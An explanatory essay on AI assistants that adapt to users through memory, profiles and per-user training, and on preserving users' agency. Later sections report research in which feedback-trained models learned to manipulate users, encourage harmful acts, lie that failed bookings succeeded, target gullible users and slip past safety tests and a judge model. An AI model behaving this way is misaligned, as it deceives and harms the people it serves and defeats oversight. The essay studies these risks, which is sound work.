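# AI systems that adapt to individual users over time, and how to preserve the users' agency

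## What it means for an AI system to adapt to a person, and what agency is

An adaptive AI assistant changes how it converses with a person or carries out tasks for them as it gathers information about that person. Many assistants now keep notes on their users across months of conversation, and some developers are building systems that continue training after release. Agency is a person's ability to form their own aims and judgements and to act on them effectively. An assistant that holds a lot of information about someone can strengthen or weaken that ability, and even in ordinary cases it can be hard to tell which is happening.

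*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes one such case. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. Whether the assistant follows her earlier instruction or her current one, it goes against something she asked for.

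In a variation on the story, Carroll and colleagues suppose that the developer trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and that in training, soothing her worries about her health raised her satisfaction more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So the assistant soothes her, and she goes on eating badly. In the end she is truly satisfied and approves of the way it influenced her, but the Alice who first asked for help might have found this outcome horrifying. Carroll and colleagues, who go on to analyse such cases mathematically, doubt that there is a straightforward answer to whether the assistant has served her.

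### Language models and how they change

Most current assistants run on a large language model, a program that predicts text. Given the words so far, it computes a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each next token, which is a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, write the probability of a whole sequence as a product of these steps:

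p(w₁, …, w_T) = ∏ p(w_t | w_<t)

where w_t is the word at position t and w_<t is everything before it. The probabilities come out of a calculation that uses the model's parameters, also called weights: typically billions of numbers, which training sets. Pre-training adjusts them little by little until the model predicts a vast collection of text well. After that they stay fixed unless someone trains the model again.

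The model's context is the text it works from when it answers: the user's message, the earlier turns of the conversation, and any standing instructions from the developer or the user, known as the system prompt. Its length is limited. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025) compares short-term context to sticky notes, which are quick to use but easy to overload and soon gone. When a chatbot appears to recall a conversation from last month, other software has usually stored text about the user outside the model and added it to the new context. That stored text is the assistant's memory, and adding to it doesn't change the model's parameters.

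Fine-tuning does change the parameters, by training the model further on a smaller and more selective set of examples. Developers use it to turn a program that only continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. A long-standing method uses human feedback, in which people compare answers and mark the ones they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the preference model, to predict those choices, then uses its scores as the reward in further training of the language model. Developers now add other material, such as examples generated from written specifications of good behaviour, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that human feedback still plays a central part. Human feedback can also encourage sycophancy, meaning that the model agrees with users or flatters them more than the facts warrant. Most of the data record what people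 liked at the time, which may differ from what served them in the long run.

### Personalisation and continual learning

Personalisation means using information about a user to change how a system behaves for that user. Kirk and colleagues write this as a change from p(w_t | w_<t), the probability of the next token given the preceding ones, to p(w_t | w_<t, U_i), which also depends on the individual user, U_i. Continual learning means that a system keeps learning from new experience after release, ideally without losing what it learned before.

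A system can tailor its answers to a user without learning from experience, or learn from experience without tailoring its answers. Sampson and Bogen show a settings page where the AI company Anthropic invites users to enter preferences for its assistant, Claude, to consider. A nurse who writes there that she wants the basics left out will get different answers than other users do. But the system has learned nothing from experience, because it adds the same line of text to the context each time until she edits it.

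Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in, provides the reverse case. It updates its Composer model in cycles of about five hours. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, distils them into reward signals, adjusts all the weights and tests the result before release, so a new version can go out several times a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a similar process for Tab, Cursor's system for suggesting a programmer's next edit, which trains on whether users accept or reject its suggestions. These models keep changing, but the changes go out to users in general and aren't tailored to any one programmer.

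Researchers define continual learning differently. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed systems should learn continually, reserves the term for a learner that never stops searching for a better way to behave, and classes periodic retraining as a series of separate problems. Cursor's cycle is arguably a borderline case on that definition. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) allows learning to happen through revisions to a system's stored records while its parameters stay fixed, provided that the records improve what the system does later and don't just let it look up more facts. On that view, an assistant that keeps improving its own notes on a user is both personalising and learning continually.

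Systems that keep retraining their parameters risk catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what a model could already do. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that successive rounds of fine-tuning can degrade even a model's general ability and its ability to follow instructions. Forgetting isn't inevitable, however. In an experiment from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), researchers trained one fairly small model through 1,500 interactions, introducing a new user preference every 500, and the model learned each new preference while keeping the earlier ones. Those three preferences were compatible, but Alice's two instructions contradict each other, so even a system that retains both perfectly has to choose between them.

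### Two accounts of governing oneself

Philosophers usually discuss the forming of one's own aims as autonomy, or self-rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes autonomy from freedom, which is the ability to act without constraints and perhaps with enough resources to make one's desires effective. Autonomy concerns whether the desires that motivate a person are authentically their own. Agency, as defined above, includes elements of both.

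On Harry Frankfurt's account, people govern themselves when they act on desires that they endorse on reflection. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire about other desires. Alice may want a burger, for example, and also want not to be moved by that craving. An addict who acts on an irresistible urge that she would rather resist fails to govern herself. On the strictest versions of this view, an addict who has no objection to her addiction does govern herself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains. Alice's order doesn't show whether she is giving in to a craving she still wishes she didn't have or has thought it over and now cares less about her diet. Refusing the order would agree with her considered judgement only in the first case.

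Frankfurt's account has trouble with the Alice whom the assistant soothed, because she does endorse her desires. Critics have long argued that manipulation or oppression can distort a person's reflection as well as the desires they are reflecting on. Adding a third level of desire to check the second only starts a regress. The usual response is to require that the reflection developed free of distorting influences. That seems right but incomplete, because we still need to determine which influences distort, and a conversation with a persuasive friend is an influence too.

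In *The Morality of Freedom*, Joseph Raz starts from a person's circumstances. He describes an autonomous person as part author of their own life. Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, lists the conditions Raz thinks this requires: suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz gives two examples of people who lack adequate options. A man trapped in a pit can choose only among trivial things, and a hounded woman can think of nothing except how to stay alive. Neither is autonomous, however clearly they think or sincerely they endorse what they do.

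Wall points out in *Autonomy and Options* that adding an option can set back people's autonomy if it entices them down a path they had earlier decided against. People also lead lives on their own terms partly by binding themselves, as they do when they marry. But they also have an interest in staying open to change and revising their plans as they learn more, so Wall holds that there must be limits to how far they can bind themselves. Alice's standing order serves her interest in binding herself, and her change of mind may serve her interest in staying open to change. It also matters that she told the assistant to refuse *any* future request, with no date or condition on which the order would lapse.

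*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly steering another person's decisions by exploiting weak points in how that person decides. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, both happen in the open. The paper holds that manipulation does some harm even when it is well meant. Someone who is secretly steered into eating better is healthier, but no longer understands why they act as they do. The definition applies less clearly to the assistant that soothed Alice. Its influence was probably hidden from her, but it emerged from training, and perhaps nobody intended it.

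Giving the user the final say does not guarantee their agency on either account. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the related point that, when work is delegated, deciding whether to use an assistant's output does not give a person control over the action the assistant carries out.

### Situational disempowerment

These accounts are hard to apply to a transcript. Sharma and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, wanted a definition that they could use on real conversations. Theirs has three parts, each a matter of degree. Someone is situationally disempowered in so far as:

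1. they have a false picture of the world;
2. the value judgements they make do not reflect what they themselves value;
3. what they do, or what is done on their behalf, does not fit their values.

An interaction with an assistant is disempowering to the extent that it moves the person in any of these directions. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead them to believe that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. Or they might know the facts and care about the forest, but come under unnoticed pressure in the conversation to rank economic need above it. Or they might understand the facts and hold to their values but, for lack of time, ask the assistant to write their public comment, which then misstates their position. Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean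 lasting principles that guide a person across situations, not passing preferences.

On this definition, deference, changed behaviour and the loss of a skill are not disempowering in themselves, though people often confuse them with disempowerment. Children defer to parents, and adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them. Deference disempowers someone only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements or actions at odds with their values. Changed behaviour alone is not enough, since most technology exists to change behaviour. A sailor who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill and is no less empowered. Losing a skill counts only when the person needs it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to them or to act on it. This is much harder to judge for someone who has stopped writing their own difficult letters than for the sailor, because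 writing them may have been how they worked out what they thought.

Sharma and colleagues also say that disempowerment is more than diminished agency, because a person can act effectively on values they acquired through coercion or manipulation. They use "agency" narrowly, to mean effective action. In the wider sense, which includes forming one's own aims, that person has lost part of their agency.

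A weakness of the definition is that it depends on authentic values, which conversations rarely reveal. So when Sharma and colleagues applied it to 1.5 million Claude conversations, they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Alice's case has the same problem. If the assistant soothed her with false reassurance about her health, her beliefs are inaccurate and the definition plainly applies. If it told her nothing false and she came to care less, the answer depends on whether her new values are her own, which is the question Frankfurt's critics raised.

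### What adapting to a person is good for

An assistant that treats everyone alike also reflects somebody's choices, so none of this is a reason to prefer one. Kirk and colleagues note that the feedback used to train such models has typically come from fewer than a hundred people, following guidelines from a few developers, while hundreds of millions use the result. They cite WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system, which put Western and US-centred reference points first when asked what a wedding looks like. A user from elsewhere has to correct that default, and has to do so again next time unless the system adapts.

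The most obvious benefit of adaptation is that users have to repeat themselves less, because the assistant already has a record of their circumstances. Its answers can also be better. For example, a tutoring system can start from what a pupil already knows, and legal information can fit the user's jurisdiction. People whom the default serves worst may gain the most. Kirk and colleagues mention disabled people, speakers of dialects and languages that developers have neglected, and people writing in a second language. They also argue that control over how a model behaves can itself support users' autonomy by giving them a sense that the technology is theirs.

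Kirk and colleagues offer these as potential benefits, based partly on experience with search engines and social media. They add a caveat about fairness, which is that people far from the default may need the most adaptation, and so may have to do the most work to supply the information that personalisation needs.

### The same knowledge helps and influences

Susser and colleagues observe that knowing a person's preferences, habits, health and finances gives the knower considerable influence over them. Largely the same information makes an assistant useful. Suppose Alice's assistant has a record that she orders fast food late in the evening after bad days at work. It could use that record to suggest at six o'clock that she cook something she likes, or to send a reassuring message when she is least inclined to question it. Kirk and colleagues find the same link between benefits and risks: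 a very useful assistant may encourage over-dependence, and a more empathetic one may draw out more private information.

A system can cause this harm without anyone intending it. Carroll and colleagues warn that if developers simply optimise a system to satisfy users' future preferences, it will tend to shift those preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Better information about a user makes their preferences easier to shift.

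Some products already collect very sensitive information. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions, describes a system called Miru that is instructed to pay attention to the user's emotional triggers and habits. Miru also records how the user responded when it contacted them before. Some companions store conclusions they have drawn about a user alongside what the user said. Those conclusions may be wrong, and the user has never confirmed them.

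Susser and colleagues recommend collecting less data and treating personalisation as a weak excuse for collecting more. That would reduce the influence, but it would also make an assistant less useful to the people a uniform model serves badly. Designers have options other than storing nothing. N.E.K.O, another companion in the same study, keeps only conversations in which the user took part and records the user's corrections. Its users may still have told it a great deal about themselves.

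## Where to keep what the system learns about a person

Suppose a user tells her assistant that she is training for a marathon. The developer can store that fact as text outside the model or train it into the model's parameters. The choice affects how deeply the fact can shape later answers and largely determines whether the user can find and remove it. Developers have six main options, and most products combine several.

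*Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) compares twelve systems that store memories as text. It breaks each into four components: how it represents and stores information, extracts it from experience, retrieves it, and maintains the store as entries age or conflict. A designer can change one component without changing the others. Training doesn't allow this separation, because a single adjustment to the parameters both extracts information and stores it.

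### A profile the user writes

The simplest store is a text box. ChatGPT calls its version "custom instructions", and OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) recommends it for things users want to state explicitly. ChatGPT adds the user's text to every new conversation until she edits it, and Claude does the same with the text on its preferences page.

To remove the marathon, she deletes the line, and the next conversation starts without it. But she has to do all the upkeep. If she never goes back to the page, then a year after the race the profile will still list her as in training, and it will never contain anything she didn't think to write.

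### Saved notes

OpenAI began testing a second kind of store in February 2024 and launched it that April as saved memories. During a conversation, the model writes a short entry, such as "is training for a marathon", to a list outside the model. In later conversations, the software gives the model entries from the list.

OpenAI announced in 2024 that users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details by itself. Two years later, in *Dreaming*, the company conceded that the feature had relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. It compared the experience to talking with someone who takes a few notes and forgets the rest. Saved memories also went out of date. Nothing in the design updated the Singapore entry after the trip, because OpenAI keeps a saved memory until the user deletes it.

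The note and the conversation are separate records, so if the runner deletes only one, the other still mentions the marathon. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users to delete both. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging.

### Retrieval from past conversations

With retrieval, nobody has to decide in advance what is worth writing down. The software keeps the conversations themselves and searches them when a new message arrives. In a common design, it splits old conversations into passages and computes an embedding for each, which is a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same for the new message and scores each stored passage by the angle between the two lists:

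similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the embedding of the message and d is the embedding of a stored passage. The software adds the highest-scoring passages to the context. If the runner asks what to eat before a long run, her message from March will probably score well. If she asks why she is so tired, it may not score well, even though the marathon could be the reason.

The stored passages don't change. If she writes in June that she has given up running, the software adds a new passage, and a later search may return either that or the old one. Removing the marathon from the system's records means deleting every conversation that mentions it and the matching entries in the search index. Those conversations could include a question about shoes, a request for help with a sore knee and an email asking for the Monday off.

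Developers can also skip the search and put the whole history into the context, which works surprisingly well. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested this on sequences of tasks whose hidden structure a system could learn only by doing the earlier ones. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names, and halfway through a migration renames the tables. To separate learning from plain ability, they ran each system with and without its accumulated experience and calculated

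gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

where r is the average reward and r_max the highest reward possible. The best system was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, at 25.4%. The same model keeping a notepad reached 18.2%. ACE, which maintains a "playbook" of lessons, reached 8.6% and cost more to run than any other system tested.

*EvoMemBench* (2026) compared 15 memory methods and likewise found long contexts hard to beat. No method was consistently best. Retrieval did well on tasks that required knowledge, while stored procedures did better when the system had to carry out a task similar to earlier ones. But these tests measure performance on tasks, using histories that mostly fit in the context. Several years of someone's conversations may not fit, and processing them again for every message would be expensive.

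### Memory synthesis

In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past conversations as well as its list of saved memories. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the company hadn't clearly explained how the new memory differed from the old. OpenAI has since said that the update introduced the first version of "dreaming", a background process that reads many conversations and writes its own account of the user. This ran alongside saved memories for a year because it wasn't good enough to replace them.

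The version that OpenAI began releasing in June 2026 is meant to stand alone. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a continuous prose profile, divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel, which replaces a list of separate facts. ChatGPT collects information as the user chats, without being asked to remember it. Depending on her plan and region, it can also draw on her uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. The background process revises the profile, and the software brings whatever seems relevant into later conversations.

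The process also updates entries as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. In OpenAI's example, a user who is back home in California asks for takeaway places that are still open. ChatGPT lists all-night places in Singapore if it relies on the old entry, but finds restaurants near the user's house if it has the revised one. OpenAI says it had to cut the computing power needed for this background reading about fivefold before it could offer the system to free users.

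Deleting a fact is now harder because the profile is only one of the places that hold it. The summary page users see is high-level and may leave out things ChatGPT can still use. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes the marathon less likely to come up but doesn't delete its source. To remove the fact, the runner has to delete it from the summary and any saved memory, then delete every chat where it appears, including archived ones, and any training plan she uploaded. If the race confirmation is in a connected email account, she also has to delete the email or disconnect the account. If she misses a source, the marathon could return to the profile in a later revision.

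Repeated rewriting can also damage what a system has stored. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) tested this with 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory. A model wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised them after each puzzle. By the tenth round, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the same puzzles had fallen to 52.6%. The rewriting caused the drop, since accuracy stayed at 100% when the model wrote its lessons from all the solutions in one pass.

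Newer models did better but showed the same pattern on a longer run of puzzles, even with full control over their own notes. GPT-5.5 went from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, still above its score without memory.

One cause that Zhang and colleagues identify is that a rewrite can drop the condition under which a lesson holds. This is easy to imagine in a personal profile. "Eats early before long runs" becomes "eats early", and the assistant starts booking dinner at half past five even when no run is planned. A personal profile differs from a set of puzzle strategies, so the drop may not be the same size. They advise keeping the original records and rewriting only when there is a reason to. That conflicts with privacy, since the developer then has to keep conversations that a summary might have replaced.

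### What OpenAI's tests measure

OpenAI judges memory by three criteria:

1. **Recall.** A user who has discussed her camera before asks what to buy for "my photography setup", and the answer should fit that camera.
2. **Following preferences.** A vegetarian who asks for meal ideas should get vegetarian ones.
3. **Staying current.** When the passage of time changes the right answer, the assistant's answer should change too.

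The Decoder reports results from OpenAI's tests of its own product. The success rate for recall was 41.5% with the 2024 system, 67.9% with the 2025 system and 82.8% with the 2026 system. The rate for following preferences rose from 31.4% in 2024 to 71.3% in 2026. razomua.media's *ChatGPT Now "Dreams" in the Background*, a weaker source, puts the 2025 figure at 55.3%, which fits between the two. Staying current improved the most over the last year, from 52.2% to 75.1%, but the newest system still fails about a quarter of these time-dependent tests.

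None of the three criteria measures the user's agency. An assistant that recalled the marathon, planned meals around it and updated the record after race day would meet all three, even if it had talked the runner into entering another race instead of helping her think about it. The third criterion also covers an easier kind of change than the one that caused problems for Alice's assistant. A trip or a race has an end date, but when a person slowly stops caring about running, there is no set date on which the system should revise its record.

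### Weights for one user

Per-user weights move the information out of text and into parameters. Retraining a whole large model for each person would leave the developer with a full copy per user to store, so the usual proposal is a small add-on called a low-rank adapter. A model contains many large grids of numbers, or matrices. Take one matrix, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 numbers. The developer freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

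W′ = W + BA

B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training therefore adjusts 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 parameters instead of about 16.8 million, or 1/256 as many. The 8 is the adapter's rank. When the model runs, A condenses an input of 4,096 numbers into eight, and B expands those eight into a correction to the output. A low rank keeps the adapter small but also limits the corrections it can make.

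If a developer adapted 100 matrices of this size, each user's adapter would have about 6.6 million parameters and take up roughly 13 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. That is smaller than many phone apps, but adapters for 100 million users would take up about 1.3 petabytes, and the servers would have to load the right one for each request.

To store the marathon in the adapter, the developer turns the runner's conversations into training examples and adjusts A and B until the model's answers fit them better. The developer repeats this as she has more conversations. The adapter then affects every answer she gets, without a search or extra text in the context. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes this as a good fit for stable knowledge that a system uses often, and notes that what the model learns this way may extend to cases beyond the training examples. The assistant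 might begin to suggest earlier nights and lighter Fridays, for example, and the runner would have no entry to look up that explained why.

She would have no entry to delete, either. Training spreads the effect of the marathon across the adapter's numbers and mixes it with everything else the developer has trained in. The developer can easily remove the whole adapter, because W never changed, but she would then lose all the other adaptation. To remove only the marathon, the developer could retrain the adapter on her history without it, or go back to a copy saved before March and repeat the later training without the marathon. Retraining requires the developer to have kept her conversations, so a design that seems to do away with stored text may need that text to honour a deletion request.

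### Updates to the model everyone shares

The deepest option is to train on many people's pooled data and change the parameters all users share, as Cursor does. One person's data can then affect the answers other people get. Retraining can also weaken a model's safeguards, which is a reason to test every version.

For personal ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI may use both chats and remembered information to improve its models while the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. By default, it doesn't train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces. Turning the setting off keeps the runner's later conversations out of training, and the developer can also leave her earlier ones out of the next training set. Neither step changes a model already trained on her conversations, and the only sure way to remove their effect is to retrain from an earlier point. One person's marathon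 will usually have very little effect on a model trained on data from millions of people, but she can't check.

### Stability and plasticity

Training on new examples adjusts parameters that the model also uses for older tasks, and by default nothing protects those tasks. This causes catastrophic forgetting. After months of training on conversations about running, the runner's adapter might lose her long-standing preference for short answers, even though she still prefers them.

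Developers have two standard remedies. Rehearsal mixes old examples in with the new ones, which again means keeping them. The other remedy penalises movement away from the old parameters. In its simplest form, training minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ‖θ − θ_old‖²

where θ stands for the parameters being trained, θ_old for their values before this round, and L_new for the error on the new examples. The number λ sets the balance. A high λ gives stability, so that the system keeps what it knew, and a low λ gives plasticity, so that it learns quickly. One setting can't suit everything about a person. The runner wants the system to hold on to her nut allergy for life and to drop her training schedule the day after the race.

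Keeping the information as text avoids this kind of damage to the parameters, but the trade-off remains in another form. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) gave agents sequences of tasks in two simulated environments and found that old and new experiences competed for limited space in the context. An old memory can stay in the store but rank so low in the search results that it never reaches the model. Too much stability is also a problem. In the database task, Asawa and colleagues often saw systems keep early, mistaken beliefs after feedback had shown that their answers were wrong.

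*AGENTCL*, a benchmark from June 2026, tests how well stored memories handle this balance. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier benchmarks often give an agent a stream of tasks without checking whether the early ones contain anything useful for the later ones. For coding, research and language reasoning, they built controlled streams in which a later task can reuse part of an earlier solution, a piece of evidence or a way of working, and compared these with naive streams, which don't guarantee any such overlap. To see which design choices mattered, they also built their own memory system, MemProbe, which stores past interactions, insights and skills and filters out experiences that look unreliable.

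The memory designs showed little difference on the naive streams. They differed more clearly on the controlled streams, mainly in plasticity, or how well they put new experience to use. On naive streams and on tasks held back from the stream, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agent worse. Shu and colleagues conclude that current designs don't yet balance learning with stable reuse.

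A memory will look good in a demonstration where every request builds on the last, but a real person may ask about marathon training and then a tax form. A fair test should include unrelated requests and compare the answers with those of the same assistant without memory. AgentCL compared only memories kept outside the model's parameters, so its results don't show whether per-user weights would do better.

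A system can also combine text and training. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) reports using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to train a model to use a fixed set of good notes. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points across the company's benchmarks, and the gains persisted when the notes changed. This is promising for deletion, because if training teaches the model how to consult notes and the facts stay in the notes, removing a fact mostly means editing text. However, the experiment used workspaces, and a developer would still have to check that training hadn't also taught the model the facts.

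### What companies have released

The personalised assistants available by late 2026 mostly store what they learn about users as text. ChatGPT has a memory, and Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has an "auto memory" that takes notes on users' preferences and feedback.

Engram is the most visible of the start-ups working on deeper forms of memory. According to Quartz (2026), it emerged in June with $98 million in funding and early partnerships with Microsoft, the workspace company Notion and the legal AI company Harvey. Its technology builds partly on a method called Cartridges. When a language model reads a document, it computes intermediate numbers that it can store and reuse. Cartridges trains a compact set of these numbers to stand in for a collection of documents, so the model doesn't have to process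 the documents again for each question. The trained set falls between text and weights as a form of storage. Reusing it takes less computation than reusing text, but a user can't read it, and editing a single fact in it is difficult.

Engram's customers are organisations, and much of its work is unfinished. AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* describes the agents for Notion and the models for Harvey as in development, and the work on Microsoft 365 as a pilot.

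First Person Labs, which came out of stealth in November 2026, aims more directly at individuals. Its founders think models can become more personal than ChatGPT or Claude Code are now, but this ambition doesn't establish that they have a working product. The Information's *Personal AI App Instinct Faces Compute Crunch* names Meta as a new rival to Instinct, a start-up's personal assistant that is popular in Silicon Valley. Meta can compete in that market without per-user weights, and nothing in the report suggests that it has released them. For now, the case for training weights for each consumer rests on research.

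### The options compared

The ratings below follow from how each option works and assume a typical design.

| Where the information is kept | Cost | Depth of adaptation | Legibility to the user | Reversibility | Ease of deleting "training for a marathon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile the user writes | Very low | Shallow: only what she writes | Full | Full: she edits the text | Easy: delete the line |
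| Saved notes | Low | Shallow: separate facts and preferences | High: she can read the list | High: she edits or deletes entries | Fairly easy: delete the note and the chat it came from |
| Retrieval from past conversations | Moderate: storage and searches | Moderate: any past detail the search finds | Moderate: she can read the chats but not predict the search | High: she turns retrieval off | Laborious: delete every chat that mentions it, plus the index entries |
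| Memory synthesis | Moderate to high: repeated background processing | Moderate: patterns across many conversations | Partial: the summary may omit things | Moderate: she can correct it, but later rewrites may alter it again | Laborious: delete it from the summary, notes, chats, files and connected apps |
| Per-user weights | High: training and storage for each user | Deep: can affect every answer | Very low | High for the whole adapter, low for a single fact | Hard: retrain the adapter without it, or discard the adapter |
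| Shared model | Highest in total, but all users share it | Deep, but not specific to her | Very low | Only the developer can restore an earlier version | Hardest: exclude it from future training, and retrain to remove it from the current model |

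## Which signals the system should learn from

Wherever a developer stores what a system learns about a person, the system needs a learning signal, which is data it can use to infer whether it did well or badly. Suppose the runner told the assistant months ago to be blunt with her about injuries, and now asks whether she can train on a sore knee. It answers that a gentle run should be fine. She gives the answer a thumbs up, chats for another twenty minutes and accepts the training plan it offers, and her watch records a run on Saturday. In May she can't run at all, and she wishes the assistant had told her to rest.

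Four of the six signals the developer could learn from here favour the reassuring answer. Only her old instruction and her later regret count against it, and developers usually have far less of that kind of data than data on clicks and time spent.

| Signal | What it reveals | What it misses | How easily the system can manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instructions | What she says she wants, in her own words | Anything she didn't think to say, and later changes of mind | Fairly hard: she gives them before the answer |
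| Thumbs up or down | Whether she liked the answer at the time | Errors she can't see, later consequences, and people who never rate | Easy: flatter, reassure or hide a failure |
| Clicks and time spent | What holds her attention | Whether she is glad she stayed | Easy: prolong the conversation |
| Acceptance of suggestions | Whether an offer suited the moment | Help she wanted and never got | Fairly easy: offer only what is safe or tempting |
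| Observed behaviour | What she does, including needs she never voices | Why she does it | Moderate: the system influences what it observes |
| Later judgement | How things turned out | Most cases, because few people report back | Harder, unless the system changes what she wants |

### When behaviour misreports what a person wants

The usual argument for learning from time spent is that people keep doing what they enjoy. It infers what people want from what they choose, an approach economists call revealed preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that this inference can be wrong even when a company cares only about its users' happiness. They compare the company to a host whose guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love the chips, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach.

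In their model of an online feed, each person has an impulsive self and a considered self. Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive self, the person moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. The expected number of items the person consumes, T, and the net benefit to the considered self, S, are

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

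Here v is the average value of an item, W is the value of whatever else the person could be doing, and q is the chance after each item that the considered self still wants more. The chance that an item sets off the impulsive self is p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. The first term of T counts the items the person wanted. The second counts the extra ones after they had had enough, with the person giving up W for each.

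If v = 3, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0, the person consumes five items and gains 10. If the company makes the feed more moreish, raising p to 0.8, they consume nine items but gain only 6. If it instead keeps p at zero and makes the feed interesting for longer, raising q to 8/9, they also consume nine items but gain 18. The company records the same average session length in both nine-item cases. If q stays at 0.8 and p rises above 0.8, consumption peaks at 15 items, where the gain is zero. Past that point the considered self stays away altogether, and the company sees a keen user suddenly quit.

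Engagement can be a misleading signal even when users aren't acting on impulse. A long series of instructional videos keeps people watching even if one short video would have been enough, and an assistant could similarly spread a simple answer over six messages.

The model is limited to a feed of independent items and a person whose preferences stay fixed. It also assumes that the considered self's preferences are the real ones, which is close to Frankfurt's view and open to similar objections. Still, the difficulty it identifies also applies to assistants, because the runner's twenty minutes of chat could mean that she found it useful or that she couldn't stop.

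### An experiment with simulated ratings

A rating seems safer than time spent, because the person has to stop and make a judgment. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what repeated training on such ratings does to a model in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model far weaker than today's assistants. It had already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their test conversations.

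In each round the model answered a new batch of users, played by other language models, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the model to produce more of the first and less of the second, then repeated the process with the updated model. They did this in four settings:

- In therapy-talk, users described a problem such as gambling or drug use and hoped for encouragement. The model learned to give it. In one conversation a pharmacist with a lottery habit suggested taking medication from work to sell, and the model called the plan clever and advised her on avoiding detection.
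- In booking-assistance, the booking tool always failed, and users couldn't see that. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to talk users out of the trip or to carry on as if nothing had happened.
- In action-advice, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.
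- In political-questions, the model learned to agree strongly with users' politics, however extreme.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At first every simulated user rewarded it, which is unrealistic for therapy conversations because many real people would welcome a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore reduced the share of manipulable users. The model received background notes on each user, much like an assistant's memory, and the notes on manipulable users contained hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. When only 2% of users were manipulable, the model still learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while treating the other 98% appropriately.

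The model could learn to target manipulable users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In follow-up tests, half the users were manipulable. When the only clue was that manipulable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. When the opening messages contained no clue, it relied on how the conversation developed and made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with manipulable users and 20% of those with others. An assistant with a long memory has many more clues. Williams and colleagues expect per-user weights to make the problem worse, though they didn't test them.

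### Why the safeguards only partly worked

The first attempted fix was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy-talk, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem. Even without the safety data, the most harmful models' scores on tests for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed.

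Next, a second model, GPT-4o-mini, acted as a judge and removed harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in therapy-talk and political-questions the trained model still learned from borderline conversations that passed, even though the judge caught most of the clearly harmful ones. In booking-assistance the trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking. The judge struggled to spot this, even though it could see the failed tool calls and had instructions to treat hidden errors as deception.

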